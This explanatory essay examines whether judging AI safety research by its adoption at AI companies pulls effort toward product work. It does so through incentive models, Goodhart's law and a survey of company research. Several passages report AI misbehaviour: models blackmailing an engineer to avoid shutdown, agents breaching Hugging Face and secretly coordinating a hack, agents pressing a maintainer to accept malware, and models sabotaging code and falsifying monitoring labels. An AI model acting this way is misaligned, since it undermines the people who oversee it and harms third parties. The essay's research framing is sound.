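# Adoption metrics and the pull toward product-aligned AI safety research

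## What does it mean to judge safety research by its adoption?

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they malfunction, or they pursue goals that nobody intended. Much of it is experimental work on existing models, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, training it to behave as its developers intend, or writing software to monitor it for bad behaviour. Some is theory about systems that nobody has built yet.

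People who fund or do safety research need a way to tell good work from bad. One way is to look at adoption, which happens when an AI developer uses a research result in training, testing, monitoring or running its models. An adoption metric is any score that credits research for being adopted now or for being likely to be adopted soon. The adopters that matter most are the AI companies, meaning the developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

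### Who pays and who judges

AI companies pay for much of the safety research, mainly by employing their own safety researchers. They also fund outsiders, and sometimes say openly why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon describing its investments in safety research as a way to "discover promising approaches towards aligning our frontier models". In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the model developer Thinking Machines Lab offered outside researchers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own model-training service.

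The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is also Coefficient. Coefficient's grantees include Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated a breach of the model-hosting site Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Philanthropic money is not wholly separate from company money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) counts AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of safety funding, and suspects that much of other large donors' wealth also depends on AI.

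Governments also fund safety research. The *Funded projects* page of ARIA, a British agency that backs speculative research, lists teams working on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Britain also runs the AI Security Institute, whose own staff test models.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where the outside money goes, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers also solicit proposals, look for promising work and start new projects to fill gaps. Because there are so few of them, a shared habit of asking "would a company use this?" could shape the field without anyone making it a rule. Hiring managers make similar judgments when they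 read a candidate's past work, and researchers make them even earlier, when they choose a project with the next grant or job in mind.

### What people count as adoption

The most direct kind of adoption is use in training. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer case at Anthropic. When researchers placed earlier Claude models in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The team wrote a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on those conversations cut the rate of such behaviour to zero, and Anthropic has since changed its regular safety training using methods from the study. Adoption was much easier here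 than it would be for a university group with the same idea, because the inventors and the adopter belong to the same company.

Companies also let outsiders apply their own methods in pre-release testing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage in any of the models, one of which was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. This kind of adoption requires the company's permission as well as a good method. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in 2026 after letting it test Mythos 5. A metric that counted pre-release tests would have given UK AISI a lower score because of Anthropic's decision.

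Adoption can also be measured by mentions in a model's published safety report, which developers usually call a system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a system card as a technical report on how developers build, evaluate and deploy an AI system. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for those two models, Anthropic amended it to credit the Center for AI Safety for its part in one test of chemical and biological risk, so a count made on the day of release would have missed the center. Mentions also differ in weight. In its *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Anthropic states that outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions, which is a much larger role than an acknowledgement implies.

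Companies also adopt safety research by running the tools it produces. Anthropic reports its models' results on MASK, a public test for deception. Anthropic also used Petri, a tool that audits a model's behaviour over many turns of conversation, for external comparisons in an April 2026 system card.

Hiring a researcher is the loosest kind of adoption. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, traces the career of Paul Christiano, who wrote theoretical papers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and later joined OpenAI. Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, argues that the engineering Christiano and his colleagues did there, chiefly on RLHF, almost immediately lost its connection to the theoretical proposals that had motivated it. If Ngo is right, counting hires would have made it look as though OpenAI had adopted ideas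 that it was not using.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent testers. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 per cent, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To qualify, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly to the finding. That definition is sensible for a study of accountability, but it excludes fixes that companies did not publicly link to a finding, so the share of findings on which companies did nothing may be lower than 86 per cent.

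Some useful research has no adoption that can be counted. A paper may change how a few hundred engineers think about a problem and never appear in a system card. In 2024, a commenter on the LessWrong post *a rocket interpretability analogy* observed that research with large but diffuse benefits is hard to credit to anyone, and that people often do it as a labour of love.

### Evidence, condition or goal

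A grantmaker can use such counts in quite different ways, and much of the argument about adoption is confused because people do not say which use they mean.

One way to judge research by its adoption is to treat adoption as evidence that a method works. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often companies adopt methods that work than methods that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that they adopt 60 per cent of the techniques that work on current models and 20 per cent of those that fail. Adoption then triples the odds that a technique works. For research on systems that do not exist yet, suppose the figures are 2 per cent and 1 per cent, because companies have little use for either kind. A lack of adoption then lowers the odds by only about one per cent, so it is almost no evidence that a technique fails. Few people object to using adoption as evidence, provided the grantmaker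 accounts for the difference between the two kinds of research.

A funder can also make adoption a condition for support, paying only for projects that a company already uses or seems likely to use soon. A project that doesn't meet this condition gets no funding, however strong the other reasons to support it.

Finally, a funder can make adoption the goal and treat each use by a company as the return on the grant. Most of the disagreement concerns adoption as a condition and adoption as a goal. Making it the goal runs into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what people chose it for. Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem when they first trained Claude on scenarios built to resemble the blackmail test. The test score improved, but scores on separate held-out audits did not. One production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a blackmail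 rate near zero this way and still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. They called such training risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A funder who rewards adoption directly runs a similar risk, because researchers can learn to get results into companies without making anything safer.

Adoption could also rise while the world gets less safe, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). The post reasons that, where regulation is weak, cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones skip them and pull ahead, leaving a more reckless developer in the lead. This argument assumes that safeguards put the companies that adopt them at a disadvantage, so it applies much less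 to safety work that also improves the product.

### Product-aligned, long-horizon, neglected

Product-aligned research is safety research whose success also makes a current AI product more useful, easier to sell or more reputable. Anthropic's advice conversations are an example, since few businesses would buy an assistant that might blackmail its staff. Long-horizon research is safety research that is aimed at systems or problems that do not yet exist and has little use in current products. An example would be a method for checking the goals of a machine far more capable than any human.

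A single funder can want both kinds of research. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research was motivated by the need for safety techniques for AI agents near human level and for techniques that could scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The two categories also don't cover everything. An outside test that exposes a hazard in a model already on sale concerns the present, but it may drive away the company's customers.

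A problem is neglected if the total effort it receives, including from companies, is small relative to its importance. A charity might see no other charity working to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers and conclude that the problem is neglected, when company staff are already working on it full time.

Counterfactual value is the value of funded work minus the value of what would have happened without the funding. If a grant pays for a monitoring tool that an AI company would have built for itself six months later, the grant's counterfactual value is only that of having the tool six months earlier. Counterfactual value can be negative if a grant draws good researchers away from something better.

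None of these terms describes the quality of the research. Product-aligned work can be excellent safety work, and the fall in blackmail by Anthropic's models is a real improvement whoever profits from it. Work that no company adopts can be worthless, though a lack of users doesn't show whether a theory is wrong or ahead of its time.

A legible problem is a safety problem that company leaders and policymakers can recognise as unsolved. The Hugging Face breach made one legible, because an executive needs no theory to understand that AI agents got into a system they should not have. A proxy task is a measurable present-day task whose success is meant to indicate progress toward a distant goal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, chosen partly because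 public tests such as MASK could score the results. They contrasted these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as drawing out what a model knows but does not report. Whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is also hard to score, as frmsaul (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. For long-horizon research, that is often what a funder wants to know.

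### The claim and the reply

Critics of adoption metrics argue that when funders, employers and researchers reward adoption, research shifts toward methods that improve current products and away from long-term problems that no company has a reason to solve. They also argue that outside money spent on product-aligned work adds little, because companies would have done much of it anyway.

Defenders of adoption metrics reply that researchers who don't answer to users can spend years on a vague programme without learning that it has failed. They argue that pressure to produce something useful forces researchers to test their ideas on real models early and frees them for better work.

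A short exchange on LessWrong in May 2026 shows both positions. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wished that the median safety researcher were much more ambitious, and wrote that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Buck Shlegeris answered that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal workings in detail, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought its apparent ambition had made the research worse. But he was glad that people had pursued the highly theoretical work of ARC, the Alignment Research Center. So at least one defender of pragmatism objects to particular ambitious programmes but not to theory in general.

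The critics predict that where adoption earns grants and jobs, researchers will propose more product-aligned projects, and fewer long-horizon ones, than they otherwise would. Their claim would be weaker if long-horizon work kept its share of grants and jobs while adoption metrics spread. A falling share would not prove the claim either, because researchers might instead have moved toward current models once those models became capable enough to show the problems that theorists used to imagine.

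## Why would rewarding adoption pull effort toward products?

Published safety research has moved in the direction that critics of adoption metrics predict. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. Work on robustness, defences, threat modelling and limiting what models can do rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Because these are shares, the number of agent foundations papers may not have fallen, but the field would need to have grown about 29-fold for that number to hold steady. The paper links the shift to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something to attack and protect. A count of papers can't show whether rewards for adoption also contributed, so the argument for a pull rests partly on how such rewards would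 work.

Adoption metrics could redirect research by giving researchers an incentive to change projects. They could also lead funders and employers to back different people and projects, and lead people who cannot show adoption to leave the field or relabel their work.

### Incentive, selection and exit

Suppose a funder says it prefers research that AI companies use. A researcher has two ideas, one for a monitoring tool and one for a theory of how goals form in AI systems, and proposes the tool because they expect it to score better. Two years later, the researcher has a record of building tools, which strengthens the next tool proposal and makes the theory look like a risky change of direction.

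Researchers who move to product work may not feel they have given anything up, because there is some safety argument for most product work. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from its beginning, gave reasons for treating WebGPT as an alignment project. WebGPT let a language model browse the internet, and the idea was roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined, and Ngo believes ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. This is one former colleague's memory and doesn't establish anyone's motives, but it shows how a researcher could move to product work and still think of it as safety work.

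Company employees may have less choice. Remmelt Ellen points out in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that managers can assign safety researchers development work they never signed up for, and that those who refuse can lose their jobs. Ellen has no confirmed case of this, so the point is about what managers have the power to do.

Selection can change a field even if no researcher changes projects. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an imaginary example in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge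 between them. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives, but Bob's output is easier to see than his effect on survival.

Rewarding adoption could shift effort toward products quickly. Suppose there are 100 researchers, half on product-aligned projects and half on long-horizon ones, and funders renew 80 per cent of the first group's grants and 40 per cent of the second's. After one round of renewals, 40 product-aligned and 20 long-horizon researchers remain. After two rounds there are 32 and 8, an 80/20 split.

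Wentworth's argument is limited evidence about adoption. He assumes that most safety researchers work on easy problems, and he accepts that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones. Bob's funders also reward tangible output, which is a looser standard than adoption. A strict adoption metric might deny Bob funding too, since companies may have no use for his results.

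Selection can also fail to work as expected. In *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack separated the effects of selection and incentives among casual workers in rural Malawi. Workers revealed the lowest rate per piece they would accept, and Guiteras and Jack then randomly varied the rate they paid. Higher rates raised output but did not attract more productive workers, and the men recruited at higher rates were on average less productive. A reward for adoption might likewise change what researchers do without bringing in people who are better at it. An important difference is that a funder chooses among grant proposals, whereas the Malawian workers sorted themselves by the pay they would accept.

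Alice's move into governance is also an example of exit. She left because she had no traction, which may be a good reason. Rewards for adoption would also push out people who are making progress on work that no company can use yet, which is a worse reason to leave. Those departures could lead to more, since the people who leave are also those best able to review and supervise the next long-horizon project. Inside an AI company, the consequences of leaving depend on who takes the job next. One reply to Ellen was that if safety-minded people turn these jobs down, people who care less about safety will fill them.

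Other researchers will stay and describe their work differently. A theorist might add a few chatbot experiments and a paragraph about deployment, and a funder's records would then show a move toward products when the research had hardly changed. Product work can also be labelled as safety work. Ngo's example is Anthropic's first paper, which set out to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and presented this as a way to tackle alignment directly. Anthropic reasoned that capable general-purpose models now existed, so there was no longer an excuse for studying the problem only in theory. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing the assistant in order to have something to align. If the objection is right, the safety field can gain product work without losing any theorists, which still lowers the share of long-horizon work.

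### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists a standard model of how incentives shift effort when a job has several parts and only some can be measured. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the narrow skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom partly agreed with the opponents. They found that paying for one task also draws attention away from the others, and that the case for any pay based on results weakens as those other tasks become harder to measure.

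A small version of the model applies this to research. A researcher has one unit of effort to divide between adoptable work, e1, and long-horizon work, e2, and chooses the split that maximises

b√e1 + m√e2, where e1 + e2 = 1.

Here b is the reward for adoptable work, and m stands for everything that draws the researcher to the long-horizon task, such as curiosity, worry about future systems or the respect of a few colleagues. The square roots mean that returns diminish, so the first month on a project achieves more than the tenth.

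At the best split, moving a little effort from one task to the other gains nothing. An extra bit of adoptable work is worth b/(2√e1), and an extra bit of long-horizon work is worth m/(2√e2). Setting the two equal gives √e1/√e2 = b/m, and squaring both sides gives

e1/e2 = (b/m)².

If the two rewards are equal, the researcher splits the time 50/50. If a funder doubles b, the split becomes 80/20. The long-horizon task is still as interesting and important, but it receives 60 per cent less effort and, because of the diminishing returns, produces about 37 per cent less output.

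Doubling b shifts effort in the same direction whether returns diminish faster or slower than a square root, but the size of the shift changes. If returns are logarithmic, and so diminish faster, the split moves only to 67/33. If returns hardly diminish at all, the researcher puts nearly all their effort into the task that has the higher reward.

The researcher in this version also has a fixed amount of effort. In the original model people can work more, as supporters of test-based pay hoped they would. But with an 80/20 split, the researcher would have to work two and a half times as much as before to keep putting half a unit of effort into the long-horizon task.

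Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked what reward the person paying should set. If a funder can measure adoption exactly but cannot measure long-horizon progress at all, the result in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* reduces to a best reward of B1 − sB2. B1 is the value to the funder of a little more adoptable work, B2 is the value of a little more long-horizon work, and s is the amount of long-horizon work that each extra unit of adoptable work displaces. If B1 is 1, B2 is 3 and s is one half, the best reward is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so the funder would like to penalise adoption even though it is valuable in itself. Researchers could avoid a penalty by not mentioning that a company uses their work, so in practice the best choice is to offer no reward for adoption.

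Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage can be best even when good measurements exist, using the example of a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure and whose care and helpfulness are not. The proof assumes that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor neglects the unmeasured part, and that the contractor will do some work without being paid for results. A defender of adoption metrics could reject either assumption. The model also assumes that the agent knows how to do both tasks, so it leaves out the possibility that a theorist on a flat grant might work hard on the wrong thing for years.

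In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the pull also depends on how an employer divides up the work. They found that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. If one person has to do both, the measured tasks compete with the unmeasured ones for the same hours.

### What happens to the metric

As effort shifts, adoption may become a worse measure of good research. The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's law* (2018) recounts that central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, each using the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down,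 and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called Britain's experience of its 1971 reform "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Goodhart meant this as a throwaway line based on limited observation, and the familiar version about measures and targets came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. His remark doesn't prove anything about research grants, but the mechanism carries over easily. In the earlier illustration, adoption triples the odds that a technique works on current models. If funders start to reward adoption, researchers may respond by offering companies free engineering help. Say adoption then rises from 60 to 70 per cent for techniques that work and from 20 to 40 per cent for those that fail. Funders see more adoption, but each case now multiplies the odds by only 1.75.

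Rewarding adoption can pull effort toward products even if nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which relying too heavily on a metric can become useless or harmful. Researchers might honestly choose problems that companies already want solved. Adoption would then rise because of the choice of topic, and a funder could mistake the increase for better research. Goodhart also noticed that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it. They may therefore overlook manipulation. A grantmaker who has to report results to a donor has a similar incentive.

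In what is now called Campbell's law, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One employment office, for example, rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. The office could count placements accurately and still do its job badly. A research funder that rewarded adoption could have the same problem, even with an honest count, if researchers concentrated on techniques that companies were already close to using. Campbell's law gives a reason to expect such shifts, but it isn't evidence that they have happened in other sciences.

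### Three proposals

A hypothetical example shows how far an adoption metric can depart from a funder's aims. A funder has $1 million and three proposals that each cost that much. Proposal A would make a chatbot's factual answers more reliable. Proposal B would detect when a model knows it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only during tests can pass an evaluation and then misbehave in use. Proposal C would look for ways to check AI work that humans cannot judge for themselves.

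For each proposal, p is the chance that the research works, V is its value if it works, in arbitrary units, and d is the chance that a company would do the same work anyway. The expected counterfactual value is pV(1 − d).

| Proposal | Chance of use in a product within two years | p | V | d | pV(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: factual reliability | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: detecting test awareness | 0.2 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.5 | 5 |
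| C: checking work humans cannot judge | 0 | 0.02 | 400 | 0.05 | 7.6 |

The adoption metric ranks the proposals A, B, C, the reverse of their order by counterfactual value. A funder who follows the metric spends the million dollars on A, the proposal that adds least.

Two factors produce this reversal. The first is that A's benefits are modest, so it comes last even when only p and V are multiplied, though the gap is small (6 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C). The second is the chance that companies would do the work anyway, which cuts A to a tenth of its value and barely changes C. Wei Dai makes the argument behind this second factor in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai reasons that companies are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well release one with a problem that their leaders don't understand. Dai concludes that, for reducing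 existential risk, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value. The formula can't produce a negative number, so it rates A more favorably than Dai would. But it undervalues A in one respect, because it doesn't count the benefit of getting a solution earlier than the company would have.

C's lead over B is much less secure. If C's chance of working is 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, its score falls to 1.9 and B comes first. The two tie at about 1.3 per cent. A grantmaker would probably struggle to tell 2 per cent from 0.5 per cent for an idea nobody has tried, and one who thought the two figures equally likely would score C at 4.75, just below B. Even if C's chance is 2 per cent, B would score 8 and beat it if the chance that a company would do B anyway were 0.2 instead of 0.5.

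So the example is a stronger argument against ranking by adoption than for funding C. The case against A also rests on an estimate, because if no company were going to do that work, A would score 6 and beat B. The whole argument depends on how much safety work companies already have reason to do. The estimates for C are harder to check than those for A, and a funder who is free to guess at small chances of enormous benefits can justify almost any proposal. It is therefore reasonable to want some outside check on long-horizon claims, even if adoption is the wrong one.

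### When the pull would be weak

The models share some assumptions that real cases may not meet. They assume that researchers can do either kind of work equally well and know what funders reward. They also hold m fixed, although time spent with real systems might give a researcher better long-horizon ideas, as defenders of adoption metrics expect.

Strong personal motivation weakens the incentive channel. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without any bonus for it, and many safety researchers chose the field because they worry about future systems. In the small model, a researcher for whom m is three times b spends 10 per cent of the time on adoptable work. Doubling b raises this to 31 per cent, which is a large change but still leaves most of the time for other work. Motivation does not protect against selection, because a funder can refuse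 to pay for the work of a theorist who won't change projects.

The reward for adoption may also be small. If rewards start equal, raising b by a tenth moves the split only to about 55/45. A funder who treats adoption as one piece of evidence among several may shift effort no more than that. But a small preference has a larger effect if many funders and employers share it, because a researcher whom one of them turns down has nowhere else to apply.

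The pull toward products also weakens when the same work serves both products and long-horizon safety. When s is negative in the rule B1 − sB2, adoptable work makes long-horizon work easier instead of displacing it. With the earlier values and s at −0.5, the best reward for adoption rises from −0.5 to 2.5. A tool that helps a company find faults in today's models might work this way if researchers could also use it to test theories about later ones. It can be hard to know in advance whether work will serve both purposes. RLHF, in Ngo's account, soon lost touch with the theory behind it. A funder who believes a project will serve both can ask what the second use would be, who would do that work, and whether a company would pay for it once the first use had succeeded.

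## Which safety research do companies already have reason to do?

To estimate what a grant would add, a funder needs some idea of what companies will do without help. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to work this out for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They counted the companies' safety papers by topic and then asked what a company stood to gain from each kind of research.

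### The 2024 count

The count covers papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website, or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation and its title contained one of a list of safety terms. Delaney and colleagues found 80 such papers and put each in the area it fit best. The figures below come from the version they corrected in late September 2024, after errors in their code had left out some papers.

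Companies keep some research to themselves, so the three also considered incentives that apply whether or not a company publishes. One is reputation, because a company known for safety attracts customers and staff more easily, and a public failure hurts it. Another is regulation, since research can help companies comply with current or expected rules. The last is usefulness. For example, researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful.

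| Area | Papers | Share | Main incentives and deterrents for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Impresses technical recruits; may help with rules on explainable decisions |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Opens high-stakes markets; prevents embarrassing failures |
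| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Governments increasingly ask for them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Curbing them could make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Fewer false answers make products more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little use for current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Could alarm the public and invite regulation |
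| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Agents need to cooperate, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Little publicity value, but no strong deterrent |

The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and the three incentives explain most of that concentration. Interpretability fits less well, because its benefits to a company are indirect. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company's values and history might explain them better than commercial incentives. They still left values out of their analysis. All three companies had cited large-scale AI risk as a reason for their founding, but it was unclear how that concern would affect which research areas they chose, and profit might matter more as the stakes grew.

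A company can also have reason both to do a kind of research and to do it badly. Regulators want safety evaluations, so companies develop them, but a company also benefits if its evaluations are easy to pass. The number of company papers on evaluations is therefore weak evidence of how rigorous the tests are.

Research within the same broad area can also differ greatly in how soon companies can use it. "Enhancing human feedback" includes RLHF, which companies can use immediately and which serves all three incentives. It also includes debate between AI systems, as well as iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, developers train a stronger system to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Both ideas address a problem that RLHF doesn't solve, how to train a system whose work people can no longer judge, but neither was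 ready for use in 2024. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the ready techniques because the benefits would come sooner and were more likely.

A funder who looked only at the shares could therefore make a serious mistake. One proposal in the earlier example, for checking AI work that humans cannot judge, would fall in the busiest row of the table, although companies might be doing very little work of that kind.

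The shares are also less exact than they look. Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, estimated that the study's data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. He also thought the human feedback category was too broad. He listed five missing papers, two of which he would count only under a similarly broad definition of interpretability. Adding all five would raise interpretability from 24 to 28 per cent. Oscar Delaney replied that the papers had not turned up in either of the study's searches, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. Interpretability would still rank second with the papers added, but one or two missing papers could easily have changed the order of the smallest areas.

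### What the companies did next

Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that they thought might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. One was model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. Publicity about such models could hurt a company, and evidence that it knew of a fault could make it easier to prove negligence later. Another was multi-agent safety, the study of risks from interactions between AI systems. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be hard to say whose fault it was.

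The third, safety by design, means building systems that are safe for reasons people can prove or understand, instead of training a model and then searching it for faults. Much of this work would require moving away from deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models.

The prediction about model organisms failed quickly. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists 63 entries from August 2024 to July 2026, and at least seven describe building or using models with deliberate faults. In one project, researchers released 56 models with hidden behaviours so that others could measure how well auditing techniques found them. In another, they trained models to sabotage Anthropic openly and tested whether the company's pre-release audits would catch them. These entries make up about 11 per cent of the list, compared with 1 per cent in the 2024 count. The figures are not strictly comparable,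 because Anthropic would be most likely to put such work on this blog.

OpenAI researchers also took up the subject in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026). They studied models that give malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code, and showed that many other kinds of training have the same effect. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports safety researchers working with Anthropic mentors, had begun similar work in May 2025. They explain in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) that they stopped after learning what OpenAI had done. Less than a year after the prediction, researchers connected with two of the three companies were duplicating each other's work in a supposedly neglected area.

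Delaney and colleagues had allowed for part of this, noting that Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue against the company's incentives. But the deterrents also seem to have been weaker than they expected. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI. Anthropic published it on its own blog, and two of the five authors work there. The same group had reported the blackmail experiments the year before. Both reports tested ordinary commercial models, so they are not an exact test of the prediction, but a company's reputation should suffer more when the misbehaving model is one it sells. Including competitors' models may have reduced the damage.

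The three also seem to have missed a way model organisms are useful to companies. They reasoned that simple, deliberately faulty models would teach a company little about improving its products. But a company that audits its models before release needs to know whether the audits work, and it can test them on a model with a known fault, as Anthropic did in its saboteur experiment.

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was misleading. Delaney and colleagues knew that their search had missed relevant work by Google DeepMind, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents. Company interest has since become more visible. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

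*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both on the test data. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same model's team did only 3 points worse.

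Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or fix a harm they found. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, finding harms and fixing them accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on the recommender task. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over safety and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team.

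Srinivasan is at Harvard, Matthews is at the Constellation Institute, and the other two authors work at Anthropic. The Anthropic Fellows Program funded the study. Under the 2024 count's rules, the paper would be classified as company research only if Anthropic put it on its website, because the first author is at a university. As companies fund more research through fellowships, a count based on first authors will understate what they support.

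Anthropic has a commercial reason to study this problem, because customers can now give work to teams of agents, and a team that neglects safety checks is a faulty product. When all the agents come from one company, blame is also easier to assign than Delaney and colleagues feared. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In both cases outsiders could identify the developer. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied only cooperative teams in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. Encounters between different companies' agents, where responsibility is hard to assign, may still be neglected.

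The prediction that companies would do little work on safety by design has held up best. None of the 63 entries on Anthropic's blog concerns formal proofs of safety, agent foundations or an alternative to deep learning. One company's blog is limited evidence, and a lack of commercial interest is not the only possible explanation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading advocate of agent foundations, had moved away from the subject by 2024 because it doubted the work would produce significant results in time. The area did have some support, since the British government had put £59 million into ARIA's research on guaranteed safety.

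The evidence is mixed on the expectation that companies would prefer techniques that are ready to use. The blog's full list, which goes back to 2022, has no entry on debate. But it has several on how to train models without reliable human labels, a problem that arises when people cannot supervise a system well. In one of these projects, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and outperformed human researchers. Companies therefore do some speculative work, at least when they can turn it into experiments on current models.

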